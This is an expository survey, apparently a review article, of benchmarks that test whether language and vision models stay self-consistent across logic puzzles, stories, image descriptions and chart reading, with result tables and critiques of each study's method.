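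The researchers tried two simple remedies. One was "query self-consistency", probably a form of majority voting over samples, and the other was to repeat the premises in the prompt that asked for the conclusion. These cut the failures of the best models roughly in half, from 18.7% to 9.1% for GPT-4. But once the premises are in the prompt, the queries are no longer fully separate. The model doesn't have to recall that dogs are mammals when it answers a question about spaniels, because the prompt already says so.

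### Spotting contradictions in a single prompt

A model may fail to detect a contradiction among statements even when it sees them all at once. *LogiConBench* tests this by giving a model two to five statements, each labeled true or false. The model has to determine whether the labels contradict each other. For example, labeling "it is raining" false and "it is raining and windy" true is a contradiction. The other three ways of labeling those two statements are consistent.

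Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 judged 90% of the two-statement problems and 87.5% of the five-statement problems correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 74% on two statements to 64% on five. GPT-4o got only 33% of the two-statement problems right, below the 50% expected from guessing. With three worked examples, its score rose to 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 59% to 85%, so some failures probably had more to do with the task's format than with logic.

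The averages also hide strong biases. With five statements and no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku called almost everything consistent. It accepted 95% of the consistent labelings but caught only 2% of the contradictory ones. GPT-5 had the opposite bias, catching 97% of the contradictions but wrongly rejecting about a fifth of the consistent labelings.

Listing every possible combination of labels is much harder. Five statements have 32 combinations, and missing one or adding a wrong one counts as a failure. GPT-5 produced the exact list in 34% of the problems on average, and most other models in fewer than 1%. But to avoid contradicting itself, a model only has to check whether one particular group of answers can be true together, which GPT-5 can usually do when it can see all the answers. *LogiConBench* does not measure how often GPT-5's own answers conflict when it can't see them all.

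### What goes where in an egg

In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) tested whether models contradict themselves about ordinary objects. They chose 100 things familiar to children, including an egg, a tree and a flashlight, and had three people diagram how the parts of each one fit together. They turned the diagrams into 11,720 statements about which part is above, inside, connected to or dependent on another. They then asked GPT-3 and a question-answering model called Macaw whether each statement was true.

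Four kinds of rules connected the answers. If the trunk is above the roots, the roots must be below the trunk (an inverse relation) and cannot also be above it (an asymmetric relation). If one part is next to another, the second must also be next to the first (a symmetric relation). If A is inside B and B is inside C, then A must be inside C (a transitive relation). Gu and colleagues counted how many of the answers that triggered at least one rule also broke one. The share ranged from 19% to 43%. One model's answers put the yolk around the shell and also the shell around the yolk.

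The models' accuracy was 54% to 59%. About 59% of the statements were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have done at least as well. The models were so poor at judging how the parts fit together that contradictions were to be expected. The results are of historical interest and are not a guide to current models.

Gu and colleagues gave a solver all of a model's answers and the model's confidence in each. The solver then found the combination that best preserved that confidence without breaking any rule. This removed every contradiction and raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points, far more than the 2.8 points from Consistency-Guided Decoding. One reason is that GPT-3 and Macaw had far more errors to correct. Another is that Gu and colleagues had used the same four kinds of rules to expand the diagrams into the list of correct answers. Answers that broke the rules therefore had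 to conflict with the answer key somewhere, and the solver could remove such conflicts using the rules alone.

### Novels and plot holes

The facts in a story can be hundreds of pages apart, and the model has to find them itself. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked people who had read a novel to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character in it. They collected 1,001 pairs about 67 books, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, so that models could not rely on discussions of the books in their training data. A model received the whole book with one claim at a time and earned credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly.

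Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Among the models tested, all from 2024, GPT-4o scored 55.8%, Claude 3 Opus 49.4% and Gemini Pro 1.5 48.1%, while every open-weight model scored below 25%. Human readers agreed with the labels on 148 of 152 single claims (97.4%), which would correspond to about 95% of pairs if their errors were independent.

These scores give only an upper limit on how often the models contradicted themselves, because a model can miss a pair without contradicting itself. Suppose the claims are that a character hid a letter in the attic and that she hid it in the cellar. Calling both true is a contradiction if there was only one letter and one hiding place. Calling both false is wrong but consistent, since she might have hidden it somewhere else. Calling the true claim false and the false claim true is also wrong but consistent. GPT-4o missed 44.2% of the pairs,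 so it contradicted itself on at most that share and probably on fewer.

The models did worst on claims whose evidence was spread through the book. On average, they got 59.8% of the pairs right when one or two sentences were enough to judge the claims, and 41.6% when the whole novel was needed. GPT-4-Turbo got 40.2% of the pairs right, although it had a perfect score on a standard test of finding a planted sentence in a long text, which is a much easier task. Karpinska and colleagues also found that the models' explanations were often inaccurate even when their answers were right, so a correct pair does not prove that a model had followed the plot.

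Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models can find a contradiction planted in a story. They had a model pick a fact from the opening act and rewrite the whole story as if the fact were false. Then they joined the original opening to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, a sailor who has lost an eye in the opening might later squint through a telescope with one eye and then the other. At least three people checked each planted contradiction, and about 70% of the stories passed. The final test has 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

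Their formal definition of such a contradiction resembles the solver test in the previous section. A statement is an error if its negation follows from everything else in the story. When two statements conflict, either one can meet this definition, and in the test, the later one counts as the error only because the altered text begins there. Sclar and colleagues also include the reader's own beliefs among the premises. The sailor's story doesn't have to state that a person needs an eye to see through a telescope, but without that piece of common sense, a solver would find no formal contradiction.

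Most of the models did poorly, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. On a second collection of stories, which averaged 2,703 words, almost all the models did little better than chance at deciding whether a story had a plot hole. Letting o1 and o3-mini reason for longer did not improve their results and sometimes made them worse.

Sclar and colleagues also examined whether models introduce plot holes into their own writing. They had models summarize short stories and retell classics in a modern setting, then checked the results with the model that was best at finding plot holes. It flagged over 50% more plot holes in the summaries than in the human-written originals, and over 100% more in the retellings. These figures depend on a detector that makes mistakes, and a summary may look contradictory only because it leaves out an explanation given in the original.

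### Questions with no right answer

In all of these tests, a model can appear inconsistent because it knows too little or has misread the text. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct and measuring whether the model stays consistent with the option it chose. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors.

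*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a guessing game. The researchers gave a model ten numbers or ten objects and told it to choose one secretly. A second model tried to identify the choice by asking yes-or-no questions. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model, in the copy, which one it had chosen. The original game continued without that question or the reply.

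| Model (without extended reasoning) | Numbers: turns on which the target changed | Numbers: games with an open contradiction | Objects: turns on which the target changed | Objects: games with an open contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

An open contradiction is one between the model's answers in the game itself, as judged by another model. The paper's formula for this score counts games without violations, but its table and discussion treat the figures as violation rates. The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 20 games per model for numbers and 40 for objects, and many games shared their opening turns.

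GPT-4o's answers never openly contradicted each other, but the target it named changed at least once in every game. Suppose the numbers include 12, 48 and 75, and the model has said that its number is even. If it names 12 when asked after one turn and 48 after the next, both fit everything it has told the other player, so someone who saw only the game would have no reason to suspect that the target had changed.

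Luo and colleagues describe this as a change in the model's internal belief, but the model may never have stored a choice. The conversation didn't record which target it had picked, and it may have named something that fitted the earlier answers each time it was asked. The targets kept shifting unless the researchers included the selected target in the conversation, which is consistent with this explanation.

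Reasoning before each answer had mixed effects. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 openly contradicted itself in 29% of number games instead of 81%, but it changed the target it named on 54% of turns instead of 38%. Luo and colleagues suspect the model was overthinking a simple task.

They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep a steadier target in the number game. Before training, it named a different target on 37% of turns and openly contradicted itself in every game when answering questions about the number. One method rewarded it for keeping its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their starting values. This reduced the changes to 14% of turns, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Another method trained it to reproduce the targets named in games that had no contradictions. The changes fell only to 32% of turns, but open contradictions fell to 14% of games.

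## Do models that describe an image correctly also answer correctly about it?

To answer a question about a photograph, a model has to identify what the photograph shows and then work out what follows from it. The answer alone doesn't show which of these steps the model got right, so researchers also ask it what is in the image and compare the two responses. They have found that models sometimes answer correctly but describe the image incorrectly, and sometimes do the opposite.

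### Ripe bananas that are green

Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, separated perception questions, which only require looking at the image, from reasoning questions, which also require logic or background knowledge. In their main example, a system correctly answers "yes" to "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" but then answers "green" to "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" The system probably didn't judge ripeness by color. It may have learned that "yes" is usually the right answer to such questions.

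Crowd workers wrote about 238,000 perception questions to go with about 77,000 reasoning questions. Selvaraju and colleagues then gave other workers the perception questions and their answers, but not the photograph. The majority answer was correct for 89% of the reasoning questions, compared with 52% when workers had neither the photograph nor the perception answers. The perception questions therefore covered most of what a person needs to see to answer the reasoning questions.

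The tested system, Pythia, was a leading program from 2018 and is far more limited than current models. Each pair of a reasoning question and one of its perception questions has four possible outcomes.

| | Perception question right | Perception question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning question right | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| Reasoning question wrong | 17.4% | 12.8% |

Selvaraju and colleagues define consistency as the share of perception questions the system got right, given that it got the reasoning question right:

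consistency = both right ÷ (both right + only the reasoning question right) = 50.1 ÷ (50.1 + 19.7) ≈ 72%

This consistency score is an accuracy on selected questions, so it should be compared with Pythia's accuracy on all the perception questions, which was 67.5%. If Pythia's answers to the two kinds of question were unrelated, its consistency would also be 67.5%. Its actual score is only about four points higher.

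*SOrT-ing VQA Models* describes a later training method that pushed Pythia to use the same parts of its network for a reasoning question as for the related perception questions. Consistency rose from 71.8% to 78.4%, while overall accuracy fell by about one point. But the baseline, which is the share of perception questions Pythia got right, also rose, from 67.8% to 74.9%. Consistency was therefore 4.0 points above the baseline before the training and 3.5 points above it afterward. Pythia learned to answer more perception questions correctly, but these numbers are not evidence that it connected its answers any better.

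The formula also leaves out the cases where Pythia got the perception question right but the reasoning question wrong. These made up 26% of the cases where it got the perception question right (17.4 out of 67.5). Selvaraju and colleagues call them clear reasoning failures, because people could answer the reasoning questions from the perception answers alone. However, those people had all the perception answers for a photograph, while each case in the table covers only one. Pythia may have got the color right and missed another detail it needed.

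### Solving a puzzle while misreading it

Language models can also answer correctly while misreading the image. Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, collected 150 diagrams from IQ-style tests and wrote a perception question for each, such as "How many triangles are in the figure?" They asked each model the puzzle and the perception question separately. In several cases, models solved the puzzle but got the perception question wrong.

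Kanade and Ganu then read the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that did best on the puzzles, with 41% correct. In 18 of its 62 correct solutions (29%), the reasoning misdescribed something in the diagram. Only 34 of the 62 (55%) were free of every kind of error, including faulty logic and arithmetic. With so few solutions, these percentages are rough. Some correct answers may have been lucky, and some misread details may not have mattered to the solution.

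Both studies used systems that are now old, and neither graded a full description of the image.

### A description and an answer in one reply

A describe-then-answer test grades both a model's description of the material and its answer to a question that depends on it. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) built one, DiagVRIQ, in *VRIQ*. In October 2026, DiagVRIQ had results for five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026.

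DiagVRIQ has 209 multiple-choice puzzles made from pictures of real objects. The model fills in the missing cell of a grid in 98 of them, picks the odd one out in 51, and continues a sequence in 60. One sequence puzzle shows a frog egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs. The options for the next picture are a frog egg, an adult frog, a fish and a lizard.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues selected the puzzles from a set of 1,391, keeping only those whose pictures can be described in words without giving away the rule or the answer. This excluded puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes. The remaining puzzles are comparatively easy. Claude Opus 5 solved 91% of them, but only 51% of the three-dimensional puzzles with real objects.

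For each puzzle, GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description, and a person checked it and corrected any errors. In a single reply, the tested model had to describe the image as if to someone who can't see it, reason about the puzzle, and then choose an answer. GPT-5.2 also judged each description against the image and the reference. It marked a description wrong if the model had misidentified, invented or left out objects or got the layout wrong, but it allowed small omissions.

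To check GPT-5.2's labels as a judge, people labeled all 1,045 descriptions too. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on 92.8% of them, and agreement ranged from 89.0% to 97.1% depending on the model being tested. Because GPT-5.2 had also drafted the references, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 label the descriptions as well, and it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4%.

The last column of the table can be calculated from their counts. For example, Claude Opus 5 solved 190 puzzles, 163 of them with a correct description, so it solved the other 27 with a wrong description.

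| Model | Puzzles solved (of 209) | Descriptions judged correct (of 209) | Solved with a correct description | Solved with a wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 190 (91%) | 179 (86%) | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 184 (88%) | 177 (85%) | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| GPT-4o | 177 (85%) | 193 (92%) | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 108 (52%) | 130 (62%) | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
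| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 56 (27%) | 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |

Even with a correct description, Claude Opus 5 missed about 9% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol about 12%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also missed about 9%. The 95% intervals for the three models overlap, so there is no evidence that the newer models are better at getting from a correct description to a correct answer.

Some of these misses may be due to poor perception. The judge allowed small omissions and was told not to consider whether the description contained enough to solve the puzzle, so a model could pass while missing a detail that mattered. In a second experiment, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave three of the models the verified description along with the image. GPT-4o still missed 10% to 17% of the puzzles, depending on the type, so missing details can't explain most of its errors. The two small models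 improved much more. On sequences, LLaVA's score rose from 25% to 67% and Qwen's from 38% to 67%. The text may have corrected what they had misread, or they may reason better about text than about images. The experiment didn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A wrong answer after a correct description also doesn't always contradict that description. A model might correctly list the egg, the two tadpoles and the four options, and then choose the lizard. The model is wrong about frogs, but its description doesn't rule out a lizard coming next. With a chart, however, the values the model reads determine by arithmetic which bar is higher, so a wrong answer about that would contradict them.

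Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give one example of a plain contradiction, from OpenAI's o3 working on another puzzle in the larger set. The model counted the logs in five pictures as 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. It then said this was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. It rewrote the numbers as 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, changing its count for the second picture from two logs to one. It concluded that the next picture should have eight logs and chose the wrong answer. The researchers don't report how many of the failures in DiagVRIQ were of this kind.

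### Whether the description carries the reasoning

GPT-4o and the newer models differ greatly in the last column of the table. When GPT-4o's description was wrong, it solved 2 of 16 puzzles, while guessing among four options would solve about four. The two small models also did about as well as guessing. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly the same share of puzzles whether their descriptions were right or wrong.

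This suggests that the newer models don't derive their answers from the descriptions they write. Both can reason before the visible reply, so they may have solved the puzzle before writing the description. GPT-4o doesn't have this step. It writes the description first and then generates the rest of the reply using that description as context, so an early mistake can carry over into the answer. The newer models also solved more puzzles than GPT-4o even though the judge accepted fewer of their descriptions, which would be strange if the answers depended on the descriptions.

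The newer models' mistakes may also have been less serious. For example, the judge could fail a description for leaving out an answer option that didn't affect the solution. The counts can't separate these explanations. Removing the image before the model decides is a more direct test, because the model then has only its description to work from.

The comparison rests on few wrong descriptions: 30 from Claude Opus 5, 32 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 16 from GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals for the models' success rates with a wrong description are 74% to 97%, 72% to 95%, and 3% to 36%, respectively, so the difference between old and new models is too large to be explained by sampling error. Errors by the judge are a bigger concern. People disagreed with it on about 13 of Claude Opus 5's descriptions and 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even if these disagreements all lowered the result as much as possible,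 Claude Opus 5 would still have solved 63% of the puzzles it described wrongly, and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%. GPT-4o's 13% is less certain, because people disagreed with the judge on about 16 of its descriptions, as many as the judge marked wrong.

If the newer models do work this way, a user can't tell whether an answer is right by checking the description that comes with it. Claude Opus 5 gave a right answer with a faulty description on 27 puzzles, and a wrong answer with a good description on 16.

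### Several cars and one answer

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher failure rate on photographs that contain several objects matching the question. For instance, a model has to answer "What color is the car?" about a street with several cars of different colors. A reply passes if it lists the possibilities or asks which car the user means, and counts as over-answering if it gives a single color. This experiment is separate from VPAC-Bench, a benchmark the paper also introduces.

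They tested five models under four conditions:

- In the default condition, the model received only the photograph and the question.
- In the evidence condition, the model first had to list the objects that the question could refer to.
- In the marked condition, the photograph came with marks on it as a visual aid, but the model got no instructions on how to decide.
- In the procedure condition, the model got the same marks and had to inspect the objects, judge whether only one fitted the question, and then decide how to reply.

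The table shows how often the models over-answered on photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection.

| Model | Default | Evidence | Marked | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99% | 62% | 95% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 10% | 24% | 11% |

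By default, the models gave a single answer 96% to 100% of the time. Listing the objects first reduced this rate for every model, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro largely stopped giving single answers. Marks alone hardly helped the other four models, while the procedure reduced the rate to 12% or less for all five. When a photograph contained only one matching object, the models still answered at least 99% of the time under the procedure, so they had not simply become reluctant to answer.

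A second set of 100 photographs gave similar results for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the exception, over-answering on 78% of these photographs by default, 25% after listing the objects and 38% with the procedure. The COCO figures for Gemini, GLM and Mistral also come from only 100 photographs each, of the 457 in the full set.

When Dai and colleagues required models to list the objects, the models committed to a single answer at rates ranging from 10% to 85%. Their abstract says that models which correctly list the objects still commit to a single answer more than 95% of the time, but their results don't support that figure. The rates were that high in the default condition, where the models didn't have to list anything.

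There is also a serious objection to treating over-answering as a contradiction, which is that the model's description and its answer can both be true. The phrase "the car" implies that the user has one particular car in mind, so a model that answers "red" may be guessing that the user means the largest or nearest one, as a person might. "There is a red car, a blue car and a white car" is consistent with "the car you mean is red". On this view, the models are following a conversational habit of answering quickly instead of asking which car the user means. That may be unhelpful, but it doesn't mean that they have lost track of the other cars.

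The default results can't rule out this objection, because those replies contain no list for the answer to contradict. The large effect of the procedure also fits the habit explanation. The procedure ends with a choice between answering, listing the possibilities and asking for clarification, which is the behavior the test rewards. It may have helped by telling the models what kind of reply was wanted, rather than how to connect what they saw with what they concluded.

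Single-color answers are harder to excuse in the evidence condition, where the reply has already listed several cars. Giving one color without saying which car it belongs to is then at least misleading, and four of the five models did this in about half of the cases or more. Such an answer strictly contradicts the list only if the model also implies that there is only one car. A follow-up question such as "Are all the cars red?" would show whether the model contradicts itself, since a yes would conflict with the list.

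Dai and colleagues also tested the models on 100 true-or-false statements about where objects are in a photograph, which avoid this kind of ambiguity. Asking Gemini 3.1 Pro for the visible evidence first raised its accuracy from 44% to 86%. Its default score was below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gain may come from a change in how it replied rather than better use of the image. The other three models tested under both conditions changed by between −2 and +9 points, which is within the margin of error for 100 statements. Describing the scene first therefore doesn't reliably improve accuracy, even when the question has a clear answer.

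### Following a caption the model knows is false

*MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) avoids the problem of ambiguous questions by adding a false statement to the prompt. Li and colleagues tested eight "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each one without writing text. Companies can use such models for routine decisions, such as whether a product has a defect or a robot has finished its task. Li and colleagues also tested, with reasoning turned off, the five general vision-language models that seven of the decision models are built on. These five models have 3 to 27 billion weights.

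The false statement was a short caption about something relevant in the image. For example, a model that correctly answers that a photographed metal part has no defect may change its answer when the caption "The part is scratched" is added. Across the benchmark, adding a false caption turned 19% of the decision models' correct answers into wrong ones, and 33% of the general models'.

To check whether the decision models could tell that the captions were false, Li and colleagues took 456 cases and asked about each caption directly, in a separate yes-or-no question about the image. The models rejected 86% of the false captions, but in the main task they still got 26% of these cases wrong. The table divides the cases by the model's answer to the direct question and shows what happened when the researchers told the model to look at the image first.

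| Answer to the direct question | Errors in the main task | Errors when told to look at the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the false caption | 21.5% | 14.7% |
| Accepted the false caption | 55.0% | 52.4% |
| All cases | 26.4% | 20.0% |

Models answered wrongly much more often when they accepted the false caption, so perception matters. But because they rejected most of the captions, about 70% of the errors came from cases where the model had correctly rejected the caption. The general models also rejected most of the false captions (83%) but got 42% of the cases wrong.

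The caption may not have caused all of these errors, since the decision models got about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks wrong even without one. The effect of the extra instruction is better evidence that the caption caused errors. The instruction cut errors by about a third where the model had rejected the caption, but hardly at all where the model had accepted it. Looking at the image first can help only if the model reads the image correctly. Randomness probably doesn't explain the conflicting answers, because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer.

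These conflicts are closer to real contradictions than the answers about cars. If a model denies in one query that the part is scratched, and in another reports a defect for which the scratch is the only evidence, its answers are inconsistent. But the two prompts differ, because the main task includes the caption in the input, and a model may treat it as information from someone who knows more about the part than the photograph shows. When the decision models had been right without a caption, adding one made them switch to the answer it suggested in 43% of the cases about industrial defects, but in only 8% of those about document types. A small defect is probably harder to be sure of than the difference between a letter and an invoice, which would give the caption more influence.

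## Do models draw consistent conclusions from data plots?

Reading a plot takes several steps. To find product A's sales on a bar chart, a model has to use the labels or legend to pick out A's bar, then compare its height with the scale on the axis. It has to do this before it can compare A with B, add up a total or describe a trend.

Plots suit consistency tests better than photographs because a program draws them from a table of numbers. The table determines every correct answer and how the answers relate to each other. For example, a total must equal the sum of its parts, and a line that starts at 50 and ends at 30 has fallen overall. Testers can compute these relations instead of relying on people's judgment. They can also change the table, redraw the plot and calculate how each correct answer changes.

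### Describing a chart and reasoning about it

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *CharXiv* from 2,323 charts in scientific papers. Each chart has four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions cover basic elements such as the title, axis labels and legend, and one of the four is about something the chart doesn't contain. The reasoning questions require combining several pieces of information. One example, from a Stanford AIMS Lab database, is which of several systems lost the most accuracy between the first and ninth sessions.

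The table shows some of the 2024 results, which cover 1,000 of the charts.

| | Descriptive questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73.7% | 32.2% |
| InternVL Chat V1.5 | 58.5% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek VL | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| Qwen VL Max | 41.5% | 24.7% |

Wang, Xia and colleagues found that models that did well on reasoning questions also did well on descriptive ones, but strong descriptive performance did not always come with strong reasoning. DeepSeek VL, for instance, did better than Qwen VL Max on the descriptive questions but worse on the reasoning questions.

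The gap between the two columns doesn't measure how often models contradict themselves because, as with the picture puzzles, a wrong answer doesn't always conflict with a correct description. The gap can also arise without any failure of reasoning. If a question depends on four readings, and a model gets each one right 84.5% of the time, it will get all four right 51% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's score on the reasoning questions. The calculation is rough, since it would predict 72% for people, who scored 80.5%.

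Descriptive questions that ask for the total number of labeled ticks on the axes come closer to testing whether models can use what they read, because answering them requires only finding the labels and counting them. People got 93% of these questions right and GPT-4o got 60%, while 20 of the 24 models scored below 10%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 82% on questions that asked it to list labels and 72% on other counting questions, but 8% on this type.

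*CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also compared descriptive and reasoning questions, using charts from CharXiv. GPT-5 scored 42.8% on the descriptive questions and 40.1% on the reasoning questions, but these scores are a poor measure of the difference between describing and reasoning. Of the 1,062 questions, 823 have no answer in the chart, because they ask about an unrelated topic or missing data, or start from a false premise. GPT-5 passed 68% of the answerable questions and only 25% of the others. More of the reasoning questions are unanswerable (80%, compared with 74% of the descriptive ones), which alone would produce a gap of about the same size.

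The questions with false premises are more relevant to consistency. Suppose a chart shows that B outsold A, and a user writes that A outsold B and asks by how much. A model passes if it points out the mistake or answers from the true values. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 49.5% of these questions, GPT-5 16.7% and o4-mini 1.9%. A model that accepts the false premise may be contradicting what it would report if asked for the two values, as happened with false captions on photographs. The test doesn't include that question, so it can't confirm the contradiction.

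Some of these failures may occur because models tend to answer whatever they are asked. Wang, Cui and colleagues deliberately didn't tell models that they could call a question unanswerable. When they did tell the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B that it could, its score on CharXiv's unanswerable questions rose from 18% to 57%.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on CharXiv have risen a great deal since 2024. In 2026, Surge AI, a data company, put the best models at around 90% and attributed many of the remaining misses to mistakes in the answer key. GPT-5.5 scores 94.6% on a leaderboard from Mercor, another data company. That single score for the whole benchmark still implies a large improvement in reasoning. Even if it pools descriptive and reasoning questions, a model that answered every descriptive question correctly would need to get at least 73% of the reasoning questions right to reach it.

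Mercor also tested models on its own extension of CharXiv, where GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8-Max dropped by a similar amount, from 92–94% on the original to about 83%. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have learned some of the original ones in training.

Surge AI's Chartography test uses charts from professional work, such as survival curves, wind roses and engineering diagrams. When the test launched, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 73.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5% and GPT-6 Astra 71.0%, all without tools.

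In its launch results, Surge AI repeatedly found that models chose the right curve and formula but reached a wrong answer because they misread one value, such as a peak that they placed two gridlines too low. Their conclusions were consistent with what they had read, so these failures are evidence of poor reading rather than contradiction. Surge AI also found that longer reasoning often did not correct the misreading.

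### The same data in a different style

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model gives compatible answers about the same data. *Unraveling the Truth* (Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that bears on this. The researchers took the data tables behind charts in ChartQA, a widely used benchmark, and redrew each chart in many styles with the plotting program Matplotlib. People checked that the questions were still answerable. Each style had the same 100 questions of each type, so any change in score between styles must come from changed answers.

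The table shows the percentage of correct answers to simple questions about charts with several data series. Most of the questions ask for a single value.

| Version of the chart | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 94% |
| Plain Matplotlib style | 43% | 67% |
| Matplotlib with values printed | 90% | 86% |
| Logarithmic scale | 41% | 38% |
| Horizontal stacked bars | 20% | 30% |

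GPT-4o scored 46 points lower on the plain versions of the charts than on the originals. The data had not changed, so GPT-4o must have contradicted itself on at least 46 of the 100 questions, answering correctly from the original chart and incorrectly from the plain one. Printing the values on the chart brought the score back to 90%. GPT-4o could evidently find the right part of the chart and read a printed number, but it often failed to estimate a value from the axis.

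*InfoChartQA* (2025) also reports a gap in model performance between infographics and plain charts drawn from the same data. But these results are for older models, and the size of the gap may differ for current ones.

Redrawing a chart in a different style exposes only errors that depend on style. A model that overstates every value by half in every style will still give consistent answers, as will one that ignores the chart and relies on memory. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found signs of reliance on memory, since some models correctly answered a few questions when the image was blank.

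### Editing the data

*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, August 2026) proposes changing a chart's data as well as its style. If a tester doubles all the values in a table and redraws the chart, the model's reading of any value should double too. Because arithmetic links the two answers, the tester can check one against the other without knowing the correct reading.

Their Equivariance-Consistency Score is the share of edits for which the prediction holds:

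score = edits where the new answer matches the prediction ÷ all edits tried

Numerical answers match if they are within 5% of each other, while names and ranks must match exactly. Khanbayov and Kurban treat an answer as unreliable if its score is below a threshold, usually 0.5. An answer can therefore pass with one failed edit out of two or three, although that set would be inconsistent under set-level consistency.

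The central result of the paper describes which errors this method misses. Call the correct answer *a*, the model's reading of it *e(a)*, and the correct answer after the edit *φ(a)*. The first reading predicts a second answer of *φ(e(a))*. If the model makes the same kind of error on the edited chart, its actual second answer is *e(φ(a))*. The error escapes detection exactly when

φ(e(a)) = e(φ(a))

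This means that applying the error and then the edit gives the same result as applying them in the reverse order. Mathematicians say that such operations commute.

Suppose a model reads every value as 1.5 times the correct one, so it reads 40 as 60. If the tester doubles the data, the correct value becomes 80 and the model reads 120. That is twice its first answer, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If the tester instead adds 20 to the data, the correct value becomes 60 and the model reads 90. A consistent answer would be 60 + 20 = 80, so this test does reveal the error.

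Another model might also read 40 as 60, but by adding 20 to every value. Doubling the data would expose this error, but adding 20 to the data would not. A third model might answer 60 from memory whatever the chart shows, and either edit would expose that.

| How the model gets 60 | Data doubled: predicted / given | 20 added: predicted / given |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 120 / 120 | 80 / 90 |
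| Adds 20 | 120 / 100 | 80 / 80 |
| Always answers 60 | 120 / 60 | 80 / 60 |

Together, the two edits expose every error of the form *e(a) = αa + β*, in which the model multiplies the value by α and adds β. If the tester multiplies the data by *c* (*c* ≠ 1), the gap between the actual and the predicted answer is *β(1 − c)*, which is zero only if β = 0. If the tester adds *δ* (*δ* ≠ 0), the gap is *δ(α − 1)*, which is zero only if α = 1. A model that passes both tests must have α = 1 and β = 0, so it reads the value correctly.

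This guarantee holds only if any gap counts as a failure, but the score allows a difference of 5%. Suppose a model overstates every value by 10%. It reads 40 as 44, so adding 20 to the value should give a reading of 64. The model reads the new value, 60, as 66, which is only 3% off, so the error goes undetected under both edits. Adding a much larger number than 20 would expose it.

Redrawing a chart without changing the data is an edit for which *φ(a) = a*, so both sides of the equation equal *e(a)*, whatever the error is. Redrawing therefore cannot expose a misreading that is the same in every style. The same is true of other changes that keep the correct answer the same, such as rewording the question.

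### Swapping the labels

Some errors involve names rather than numbers. Suppose a chart shows six products, A to F, and B sold the most. A model that always confuses A with B answers that A sold the most. If the labels A and B are then swapped on the chart, the best seller is labeled A, and the model answers B. The swap should change an answer of A to B, so the model passes the consistency test even though both answers are wrong. The test misses this error because the confusion commutes with the swap, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same answer.

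Moving every label one place along works better, so that A becomes B, B becomes C, and so on, with F becoming A. The best seller, previously labeled B, is now labeled C, and the model gets this right because it doesn't confuse C with any other label. But its first answer was A, so a consistent second answer would have been B. The mismatch reveals an error.

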